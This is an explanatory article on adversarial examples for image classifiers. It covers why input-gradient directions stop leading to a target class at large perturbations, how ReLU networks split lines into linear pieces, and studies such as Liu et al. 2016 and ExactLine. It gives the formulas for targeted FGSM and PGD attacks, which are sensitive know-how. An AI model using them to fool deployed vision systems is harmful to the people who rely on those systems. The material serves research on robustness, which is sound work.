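# Why gradient directions stop leading to a target class at large perturbations, and why a class can appear in several separate regions

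## Classifiers, input gradients and targeted perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pug" or "viaduct". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can get a wrong label by slightly changing the pixels in a carefully chosen pattern. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The usual way to find one starts from the classifier's input gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower a chosen score.

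A gradient describes a network's behavior only near the image where it was computed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved a photograph of anemone fish both ways along one network's gradient direction. Moving it one way lowers the probability of the correct label, and the label soon changed, as expected. Moving it the other way raises that probability at first, but the label soon changed there too, much sooner than along a random direction. Along a similar gradient line, they also saw the correct label disappear and return more than once.

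That leaves two things to explain: why the gradient stops being a guide, and why one class can turn up in several separate places.

### Images, logits and decision regions

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of h by w pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3hw numbers in total. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats this list as a vector x. In an 8-bit image, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing results requires checking the scale. A perturbation is a vector with the same number of entries that is added to x.

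The network computes one raw score per class, the logit zᵢ(x). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Only differences between logits matter here. Add 5 to all of them and every probability stays where it was. A class can therefore gain logit and still lose probability, if a competitor gains faster. What settles whether the classifier outputs a target class t is the margin, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

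mₜ(x) = zₜ(x) − max zⱼ(x), taken over all j ≠ t

The classifier outputs t when the margin is positive. A label's decision region is the set of inputs that get that label, and the decision boundary is where the two highest logits tie. This definition allows a region to have several separate pieces.

### The input gradient and the perturbation line

For any score f, the input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f with respect to the pixel values. Fix a direction δ of length 1 and move a distance B from the image. The points x + Bδ form a perturbation line, and near its start

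f(x + Bδ) ≈ f(x) + B · (∇f(x) · δ)

The right-hand side is largest when δ points along the gradient, which is the reason for following it. But the formula leaves out any change in the gradient along the way. This omission hardly matters when B is small, but it makes the formula unreliable when B is large.

Attacks usually differentiate a loss instead of a single logit. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y(x), which is small when label y has a high probability. To push an image toward a target t, an attacker lowers J(x, t). Working out the derivative gives the steepest way down:

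−∇J(x, t) = ∇zₜ(x) − Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ∇zⱼ(x)

This is the direction that raises the target's logit, minus an average of the directions that raise each class's logit, weighted by the current probabilities. If the network gives the correct label y almost all the probability, this is roughly ∇zₜ − ∇z_y, which pushes the target's logit up and the correct class's down. The other 998 classes in a 1,000-class problem have almost no effect on the direction.

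### One-step attacks

An untargeted attack looks for a nearby image that gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack looks for one that gets a particular wrong label, which is harder. How much harder depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases: a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one.

A one-step attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step. The targeted fast gradient attack is

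x′ = clip( x − B · ∇J(x, t) / ‖∇J(x, t)‖₂ )

The division rescales the gradient to length 1, and the minus sign makes the image move a distance B downhill on the target's loss. Clipping then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255. This bends the path slightly, because values that reach a limit stay there while the rest keep changing. An untargeted attack replaces t with the correct label and the minus sign with a plus, so the image moves uphill on the correct label's loss.

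The better-known variant keeps only the signs of the derivatives:

x′ = clip( x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t)) )

Every value with a non-zero derivative now moves up or down by exactly ε, however small that derivative is. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the untargeted form as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and derived it from a linear model, whose score is the sum of the inputs multiplied by fixed weights. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, so in a photograph with 150,000 values, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

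For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the same limit increases the loss more than the FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the step to work on them too. In their best-known demonstration, a perturbation the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

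FGSM works, but the linear explanation for it has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks that are exactly linear over short stretches and change slope between them. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The network is therefore especially nonlinear in the direction where attackers most want a linear approximation to hold.

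Attack results also show signs of this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the error rate under untargeted FGSM on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 grey levels, even though the largest step was sixteen times as long as the smallest.

### Iterative attacks

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and look again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the sign method. Their targeted version starts at x₀ = x and repeats

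xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇J(xₖ, t)) )

Each round computes the gradient at the current image xₖ, moves every value by a small amount α, and applies the projection Π, which returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. If no value may differ from its original value x by more than ε, the projection clips each value so that it stays between x − ε and x + ε and between 0 and 255. If the rule limits the total length of the perturbation, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits.

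Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That makes 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a value to reach the edge of its allowance with a few steps to spare. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, because ImageNet contains many similar classes and an untargeted attack often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

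In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the general form of the method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and restarted it from many random points within the allowed set. They found successful perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so they pointed partly against it. Overall, the perturbations also aligned less with that gradient as they grew. A one-step attack cannot find such points because it never recomputes the gradient.

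*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD is still the usual benchmark attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the common criticism that FGSM underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability.

### How large is a large perturbation?

Three measures of size are in common use. For a perturbation d with N entries:

- The L2 length is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ dᵢ²).
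- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, max |dᵢ|.
- The root mean square (RMS) change is the L2 length divided by √N, a typical change per value.

The RMS change cannot exceed the L-infinity size. The two are equal when every value moves by the same amount, as in an FGSM step before clipping. A fast gradient step that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign changes pixels with large derivatives the most, so some of them move by much more than the RMS change.

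The L2 length of a perturbation depends heavily on the size of the image, so it is easy to misread. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the source of one of the networks in the 2016 study, fixes the input at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, which is 150,528 values. The L2 length is the RMS change multiplied by the square root of that number, about 388. An RMS change of 23 grey levels, typical of the 2016 study, is therefore an L2 length of about 8,900 grey levels.

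Robustness tests allow far smaller perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the leaderboard that most of the field uses. It limits changes to 4 grey levels per value for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 images. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the L2 length to 0.5, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The limits come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same under every allowed perturbation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses them. In common units, these limits compare with the 2016 study as follows.

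| Setting | Numbers per image | RMS change (grey levels) | L2 length (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, L2 limit of 0.5 | 3,072 | at most 2.3 | at most 128 |
| CIFAR, 8 levels per value | 3,072 | at most 8 | at most 443 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 150,528 | at most 4 | at most 1,552 |
| Liu and colleagues, typical attack | 150,528 | about 23 | about 8,900 |

So the typical perturbation in the 2016 study is nearly six times as long as the longest one in the ImageNet test, and large enough for people to see. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at or below 16 levels per value, where the perturbation looks like slight noise or goes unnoticed. They found that FGSM steps approaching 128 levels made the pictures unrecognisable. For these phenomena, "large" means RMS changes in the tens of grey levels, which visibly change the picture but generally leave its content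 recognisable.

How much a large perturbation reduces accuracy depends mostly on its direction. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with an RMS change of 23.6 to their test images, the five networks still labelled 67% to 86% of the images correctly. After an untargeted fast gradient step of about the same size, each network correctly labelled only 1% to 5% of the images made against it.

### The design of the 2016 study

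Liu and colleagues used five networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design but differ in depth, plus GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They randomly chose 100 ImageNet validation images that all five networks classified correctly, so that mistakes the networks already made would not count as successful attacks.

They then chose a target label for each image by hand, always one far in meaning from the true label. The targets were window screen for the viaduct, rose hip for the dogsled and hamster for the broccoli. This choice prevents confusion between similar classes from inflating the success rates. It also makes the task about as hard as a targeted attack can be, so the success rates are of little use for estimating how easily an attack could change a label to a similar one, such as pug to bulldog.

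On these images they compared the fast gradient attack and its sign version with an iterative search that ran 100 steps of the Adam optimiser. They matched the fast gradient attack's average RMS change to the iterative search's, at around 23. They counted how many altered images a network still labelled correctly for untargeted attacks, and how many got the target label for targeted ones. They made both counts on the network under attack and on the other four, because they were mainly interested in transfer, meaning how well a perturbation computed on one network works on another.

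The study's geometric evidence is much thinner than its evidence on success rates, which were measured on 100 images, because the maps of decision regions rest on very few. The maps show the label that each network gave at every point of a plane through a single photograph of anemone fish. One axis of the plane was the gradient direction of VGG-16, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it.

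The five networks are now dated. Their accuracy on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 68.3% for VGG-16 to 74.6% for ResNet-152, while the best figure Bunzel lists is 91.0%, from 2022. None of them was adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs perturbed to raise the classifier's loss. Such training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but Swin-L, an adversarially trained network used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), labels 79.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, more than any of the 2016 networks. It still labels 62.3% correctly when AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, can change each value by up to 4 grey levels.

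## What class scores do along a straight line of perturbation

Along a perturbation line x + Bδ only the distance B changes, so one can draw each logit as a curve:

gᵢ(B) = zᵢ(x + Bδ)

A 1,000-class network gives 1,000 curves on the same plot. The predicted label changes wherever a different curve becomes the highest. Whether the network can predict a class, stop predicting it, and then predict it again farther along the line depends on the shapes these curves can take.

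### Straight logits allow one interval per class

Suppose every curve is a straight line, gᵢ(B) = aᵢ + sᵢB. This is the case for a linear classifier, where aᵢ is the logit at the original image and the slope sᵢ is the class's weight vector multiplied by δ. The target class t beats another class j at every distance B for which

(sₜ − sⱼ) · B > aⱼ − aₜ

If the slopes differ, the distances at which t scores higher than j form a half-line. It contains every distance beyond some point if t has the larger slope, and every distance before some point if j does. If the slopes are equal, t scores higher than j everywhere or nowhere.

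The predicted label is t at the distances where t beats every other class, which form the intersection of these half-lines. If the intersection contains two distances, then each half-line contains both of them and everything in between, and so does the intersection. Each class therefore wins on at most one interval.

If class scores change linearly along the line, then as the perturbation grows, each new highest-scoring class has a larger slope than the last. K classes therefore allow at most K − 1 label changes, and the class with the largest slope has the highest score at all sufficiently large perturbations.

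If a class disappears and then returns along a straight line, the logits are therefore not linear. The correct label did this in the 2016 study. This inference requires a straight path. Clipping bends the path, and even a linear classifier can then stop predicting a class and later predict it again.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is linear.

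*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) constructs the set of inputs that share one pattern of switches layer by layer. In the first layer, each unit's sum is a linear function of the image, so requiring the sum to keep its sign confines the image to one side of a flat boundary. Among the images that meet all the first-layer conditions, the second layer's sums are also linear in the image, so each unit there adds another flat boundary, and so on to the last hidden layer. The paper's network for MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, so each linear region had to satisfy 3,072 such conditions, plus 1,568 that keep the pixels within their range. The same method works with convolutions and batch normalisation, and with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small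 window and adds more conditions.

A set bounded in this way is convex, so a straight line passes through it at most once. These sets therefore divide the perturbation line into segments, and each logit is linear along each segment. The logits are continuous where two segments meet, but their slopes can change there.

The one-interval result still holds inside each piece, so a class can have the highest score on at most as many separate intervals as the line has pieces. A class can therefore lose the highest score and regain it only if the line has at least two pieces, and a network with thousands of pieces easily meets this condition.

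### Finding every breakpoint

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, gives an algorithm called ExactLine that finds all the pieces between two inputs Q and R. It works through the network one layer at a time.

A layer that only computes weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no breakpoints. A ReLU layer adds one wherever a value crosses zero. Along the segment, value i is Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), where α runs from 0 at Q to 1 at R, so the crossing is at

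α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

The algorithm computes this fraction for every unit, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and sorts them. For max-pooling, it follows the segment until a different entry in a window becomes the largest.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that scores loan applicants by age and income. The line runs from an applicant aged 20 with an income of $30,000 a year to one aged 30 with $50,000. One unit's sum rises from −1 to 2 along the line, so the unit switches on at age 23⅓, a third of the way along. The other's falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off at age 26⅔, two thirds of the way along. These two breakpoints divide the line into three pieces.

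In a deeper network, each piece leaves the first layer as a straight segment, so the algorithm can treat it as a new input line for the next layer. Any breakpoint it finds there maps back to the original line by proportion, so a breakpoint 40% of the way along the transformed segment is also 40% of the way along the original piece. Repeating this to the last layer gives the exact behaviour of the network at every point on the line.

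A ReLU layer with d units can cut a segment in at most d places, so l layers can produce at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces, or about a billion for three layers of 1,024 units. Real networks produce far fewer because most units never switch on or off along a given line. ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, though ImageNet networks with large max-pooling layers took over an hour.

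*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explained why the count is so low. It proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of pieces on a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units. A typical unit's sum does not rise and fall many times along the line, so it crosses zero only a few times and adds few breakpoints. Exponential counts are possible, and a known construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, but adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth.

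Training did not push networks toward such constructions in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments with small fully connected networks on MNIST. The number of pieces started out almost equal to the number of units, dipped early in training and then recovered, staying close to its starting value throughout. At about one piece per unit, the network with three layers of 1,024 units would have about 3,000 pieces on a line instead of a billion.

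### A target that wins twice

Three hidden units are enough to make a class return. Let the source class, the one the network predicts at the original image, have a constant logit of 1, and let the target's logit be

g(B) = 2·ReLU(B) − 4·ReLU(B − 1) + 4·ReLU(B − 2)

Only the first unit is on up to B = 1, and the slope is 2. At B = 1 the second unit switches on and adds −4 to the slope, making it −2. At B = 2 the third unit switches on and adds 4, so the slope is 2 again.

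| Distance B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction from the slope at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Predicted label | source | tie | target | tie | source | tie | target |

The target wins when B is between 0.5 and 1.5, loses between 1.5 and 2.5, and wins again beyond 2.5. The slope at the start, measured just after B = 0 because the first unit switches on there, predicts a win everywhere beyond 0.5. This prediction is exact up to B = 1, but at B = 2 it gives a margin of +3 when the true margin is −1. An attacker who doubled a successful step of length 1 to be safe would therefore fail.

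The gradient at the start gives no indication of this, because the second and third units are off there and contribute nothing to it, whatever their weights.

A ReLU network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many linear pieces, so every line has a last breakpoint. Beyond it, all the logits change linearly, as they do here after B = 2. In practice, the image may reach the limits on pixel values long before that point.

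### What ExactLine measured

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces along lines from an all-black image to CIFAR-10 test images for three convolutional networks of increasing size. Excluding some outliers, the averages were about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100.

They needed the piece counts to check integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by averaging the gradient along this kind of line. The number of samples its inventors recommend gave errors of 24% to 45%. But about 140 to 270 evenly spaced gradients were enough to reduce the error to 5%, even on the lines with thousands of pieces. So the average slope along a line is much easier to estimate than the piece count suggests. The individual slopes may still vary a great deal, which averaging would hide.

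On MNIST, with an ordinarily trained network, lines toward FGSM images had moderately more pieces per unit of distance than lines in random directions. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for roughly a quarter of the images the FGSM direction had no more pieces than a random one. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

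Counting the pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes from one to the next. Zhang and Wu found that neighbouring regions tend to have closely related gradients, and a curve made of a thousand slightly different slopes can look almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece of the line to the FGSM image, weighting each piece by its length, and found a mean error above 250%.

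That is a very large error for anyone using the first gradient to predict scores, but it combines changes in the gradient's direction and length. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the first gradient, a gradient that reversed without changing length would give 200%. One that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its length would give 250%, yet the FGSM step would be just as good as before, because it uses only the gradient's signs. The figure therefore shows that the first gradient predicts the size of the effect badly, but not how far the gradient turned.

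Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They considered a head-on encounter and varied only the distance to the other plane. Over one stretch of distances the network advised "weak left", except for an interval in the middle where it advised "strong left". A plot made by sampling points along the same line missed that interval completely, so the two separate "weak left" intervals looked like one. Sampling a line can't rule out a label, because the label may occur only between the sampled points.

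### The linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur used these results to question the linear explanation behind FGSM. That explanation contradicted an earlier view that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear explanation by noting that designers choose ReLU and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that even networks with S-shaped units work best when most units stay in the straight part of the S.

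According to the linear explanation, the logits change almost linearly along a line of perturbation. Any direction that points even partly along the loss gradient should therefore produce a wrong label once the step is long enough, and the label should stay wrong over a broad, unbroken range of step sizes.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits of an MNIST network as they moved a picture of a 4 forward and backward along the fast gradient sign direction. The network used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums and so are also piecewise linear. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network predicted the correct label only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels on either side were stable over wide ranges. At large distances the predictions became extreme. Linear logits would also produce extreme predictions,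 since the gap between two of them grows in proportion to B and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability close to 1.

One picture and one small network are weak evidence, but other experiments in the work support the same conclusion. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a plain linear classifier on adversarial images made for the maxout network. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, whose scores peak at a central point and fall away in every direction. Given pure noise, the maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases, while a radial basis function network never did.

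Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, though they first read it as requiring an image and its FGSM counterpart to share a linear piece. A plot with visible bends already rules out a shared piece. Their evidence against a roughly constant gradient is the 250% error, which may partly reflect a change in the gradient's length.

The linear explanation best explains why one small step so often causes some error, because that only requires any other class's logit to overtake the correct one. Predicting where a particular class will have the highest logit at a large distance requires the slopes of all the leading logits to stay roughly constant, and the explanation gives no reason to expect that in a network with thousands of linear pieces.

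Liu and colleagues made the corresponding plot for their ImageNet networks. It shows the logits of the correct label and of the ten labels that each network ranked highest on the original image, against the distance B along the fast gradient direction. They cite it to explain why the anemone fish photograph lost its correct label when moved in the direction that should have strengthened that label. In their account, the gradient direction changes so much at larger distances that following the original direction no longer raises the correct label's probability.

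The plot follows only labels that ranked high at the start, so it would not show a label that begins in 400th place and wins at a distance of several thousand grey levels. Liu and colleagues' hand-picked targets are likely to start low, because they are all far in meaning from the true label. The correct label's probability can also fall without its logit falling, so only a plot of the margin would show which label wins.

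### Smooth activations and transformers

Transformers, which are now widely used in image recognition, usually replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU. GELU multiplies its input a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a (*DAVE*, 2026). The result is close to a for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, with a gradual bend in between. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that this smoothness removes the sharp line between a unit being on and off, so the boundaries between linear regions blur. A transformer's attention layers are not piecewise linear either, because they multiply functions of the input together. The network therefore has no linear pieces to count, and ExactLine does not apply.

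A class can also lose and then win again when the activation function is smooth. If GELU replaces each ReLU in the three-unit example, the target wins from about 0.67 to 1.16 and again from about 2.7. The first interval is shorter than with ReLU because GELU's smooth bends round off the peak. The slope at the start is now well defined, at 0.99, but extrapolating from it still misses the gap between the two intervals, giving a win everywhere beyond about 0.55.

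*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) argues that GELU is almost straight over most of its input range, so a linear layer can perform much of the computation in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) found that in the language model GPT-2, the best linear substitute explained 99.6% of the variation in one block's output but only 22% in another's. Both papers study single blocks on ordinary text, so they don't show how a final score changes along a line through image space. One strongly nonlinear block could be enough to make the score curve along that line.

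Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured that more directly in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. They tested seven trained image encoders, including ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and several vision transformers. An encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a classifier's logits are weighted sums of those numbers. The researchers perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images in random directions and recorded the point at which the embedding's actual change differed from the gradient-based prediction by more than 10%, in size or in direction.

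The median departure from linearity came at an RMS change of 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels changes it by about 0.29. ResNet-50 departed at 0.15 and a comparable vision transformer at 0.16, so the transformer, which is smooth, was no more linear in practice than ResNet-50, which has sharp corners. The typical perturbation in the 2016 study was 23 grey levels, about 150 times as large as the change at which either network departed.

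Beyond that point, the embedding's movement depended on the direction. Along random directions it at first moved farther than predicted, then less than predicted from somewhere between 4 and 20 grey levels. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the embedding was still moving faster than at the start, but it kept changing direction, so less of the movement added up. Along the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive, the embedding moved less than predicted from the start, and by 1.17 grey levels it had typically moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance. The straight-line prediction therefore fails soonest along sensitive directions, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

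A bent embedding does not force every logit to bend, because a logit depends on only one combination of the embedding's numbers. But two tests on complete ImageNet classifiers, again with both ReLU and GELU networks, found errors in linear predictions of the scores themselves. In the first, Szymkowiak and colleagues took a step of 0.357 grey levels chosen to raise the classifier's confidence. The logarithm of its top probability, softened by a high temperature setting, moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. This is roughly accurate enough for the linear explanation, but not for predicting scores at large perturbations.

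The second test used DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, calculates where the nearest decision boundary should be and steps just past it. On a linear classifier, the first step would always change the label. Here it changed the label for 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, although the median step was only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. When the first step fails, DeepFool recalculates the gradient and steps again. Where the first step went more than ten times beyond the range of the linear prediction, DeepFool typically needed three or four steps in total.

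## How the input gradient turns with distance

DeepFool often needs a second step because the slope it measures at the original image changes as the perturbation grows. How quickly the slope changes depends on the curvature along the direction of travel. A short calculation with slope and curvature is enough to show two failures that attackers encounter at large perturbations. A step can overshoot the target class, or there may be no step length that reaches it.

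### A gain that peaks and then falls

Let δ be the direction of the target margin's own gradient at the image. The slope at the start is then the length of that gradient, g. Suppose the slope falls by k for every unit of distance, so the curvature is −k. To second order,

m(x + Bδ) ≈ m(x) + gB − ½kB²

The slope at distance B is g − kB. It reaches zero at B = g/k, where the margin has gained g²/2k, and beyond that point the margin falls. With g = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the peak is at B = 10:

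| Distance B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gain in margin | 0 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 0 |
| Gain predicted from the first slope | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

If the target starts out behind by 2, extrapolating the first slope gives a win from B = 4 onward. But solving 0.5B − 0.025B² = 2 gives B = 10 ± √20, so the target wins only between about 5.5 and 14.5. If it starts out behind by 3, extrapolating the first slope gives a win from B = 6, but the gain never exceeds 2.5, so the target never wins on the line. In general, a target can win only if the distance extrapolated from the first slope is less than half the distance to the peak.

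A constant k is a simplification. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear piece, so k stands for the average rate at which the slope falls over many pieces. With a parabola, the target can also win on only one interval, whereas the slope in the three-unit example above fell and then rose again.

The slope at any point on the line is the length of the gradient there multiplied by the cosine of its angle to δ. Progress therefore stops when the gradient has turned through a right angle. A smaller turn need not slow the attack at all: a gradient that turns by 60° and doubles in length gives the same slope as before. Much of the research on this question uses a single number that combines the two effects, the relative gradient change:

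α = ‖∇f(x + Bδ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

If α is below 1, the slope is still at least (1 − α) times its starting value, so the score is still rising. If α is 0.5, the gradient has also turned by at most 30°. If α is above 1, we can't tell from α whether the score is still rising, because the gradient may have reversed or may have grown without turning.

### Switching units and shifting weights

The gradient of an attack's loss can turn for two reasons. First, the network's units switch on and off along the line, which changes the gradients of the logits. Second, a targeted attack follows the gradient of log pₜ, which is the target's logit gradient minus an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. These probabilities change along the line even if every logit gradient stays constant, so the loss gradient turns even in a linear classifier once another class takes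 the lead.

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, u and v, and three classes. The source class has a constant logit of 10, the target's logit is 4 + u, and the third class's logit is 2u + v. At u = v = 0, the source has 99.7% of the probability, so the gradient of log pₜ points almost exactly along u. If an attacker keeps moving in that direction, the third class overtakes the source at u = 5, where the target's logit is only 9. At u = 8, the third class has 98% of the probability, and the gradient is about (−0.98, −0.98), which is 135° from its initial direction. The target's logit rises at a constant rate along this line but is never the largest of the three.

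The target class does win at other points, such as u = 7 and v = −4, where its logit is 11 and both of the others are 10. An iterative attack can find such a point because its later gradients lower v, which keeps the third class's logit below the target's. The first gradient has almost no component along v because the third class starts with a probability of about 0.005%.

In a linear classifier with a softmax output, the slope of log pₜ along a fixed direction never increases with distance, because log pₜ is a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which makes it concave. The margin is also concave, because it is the target logit minus the largest of the other logits, all of which are linear. The gradient at the starting point can therefore overestimate the gain from a long step but never underestimate it. In a network whose units switch on or off along the way, the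 gradient can overestimate or underestimate the gain.

For an untargeted attack on the correct label y, let qⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − p_y) be each rival's share of the probability that y does not have. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇J(x, y) = (1 − p_y) · (Σ qⱼ ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), summed over all j ≠ y

The input gradient points away from the correct class and toward a weighted mix of the competing classes, so its direction changes as the weights change. Liu and colleagues used a different loss, log(1 − p_y), for their untargeted attacks. Its gradient is scaled by p_y instead of 1 − p_y, so it differs only in length, which the fast gradient attack discards.

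### Stepping the other way

Reversing the untargeted step took the anemone fish photograph out of the correct region much sooner than a random direction did, although it should have made the correct label more secure. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the gradient changing direction. They based this explanation on a map of that one photograph and a plot of the logits against distance, and did not measure how far the gradient turned. The map can also be used to test the explanation only for VGG-16, one of the five networks, because its horizontal axis is VGG-16's gradient. The other four networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to VGG-16's, with an average cosine of 0.02, so moving left along the axis was never the way to strengthen the correct label for them.

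Even for VGG-16, the logit gradients may not have turned. The reversed step raises the correct class's logit relative to those of its current rivals, but with 1,000 classes there may well be another whose logit rises faster in that direction. If that class starts with almost no probability, it has almost no effect on the gradient used for the step, yet its logit can become the highest farther along the line even if every logit changes linearly. This could not happen in a linear classifier with two classes. Telling the two explanations apart would require the logit gradients at both ends of the line.

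The comparison with a random direction is less surprising than it looks, because a logit's slope along a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is typically only about 1/388 of the length of its gradient. Many logits probably change much faster than that along a direction to which the network is sensitive, whether one moves forward or backward. The early exit is therefore good evidence that the original gradient fails as a guide at large distances, but weak evidence about the cause.

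### Three distance scales

The mathematical theory mostly concerns networks with random weights, where it is possible to prove how steady the gradient is. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output whose sign is the label:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

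Here ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, and the weights wᵢ are random normal vectors of length about 1. The input has d values and length √d, so each value is typically about 1 in size.

With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. For a smooth activation, the curvature in any direction is at most of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the earlier calculation's terms, g is about 1 and k is at most about 1/√d, so the gain peaks at a distance of at least about √d. But changing the sign of the output takes a distance of only about 1. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so if the constants were all 1, the label would flip at a distance hundreds of times smaller than the peak's.

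Bubeck and colleagues distinguished these scales:

- Macroscopic steps are comparable in length to the input itself, √d. The function may be very complicated at this scale, and the theory makes no claim about it.
- Mesoscopic steps are much shorter than √d. Here α is close to zero and the function is almost linear.
- Microscopic steps are much shorter than 1. They need separate treatment only in ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps whenever a unit switches.

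A lemma bounds the error in using the first gradient to predict how much a step will change the output. The error is at most the predicted change multiplied by the largest α within the step's length. If α never exceeds 0.1, a predicted change of 2 is wrong by at most 0.2.

For smooth activations, the theorem requires a slope that is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. The number of units must exceed a modest minimum and grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, the number of units must exceed the number of inputs by a factor of about log² d, and the upper limit on units is tighter. In both cases, a single gradient step of roughly constant length changes the sign of the output with high probability.

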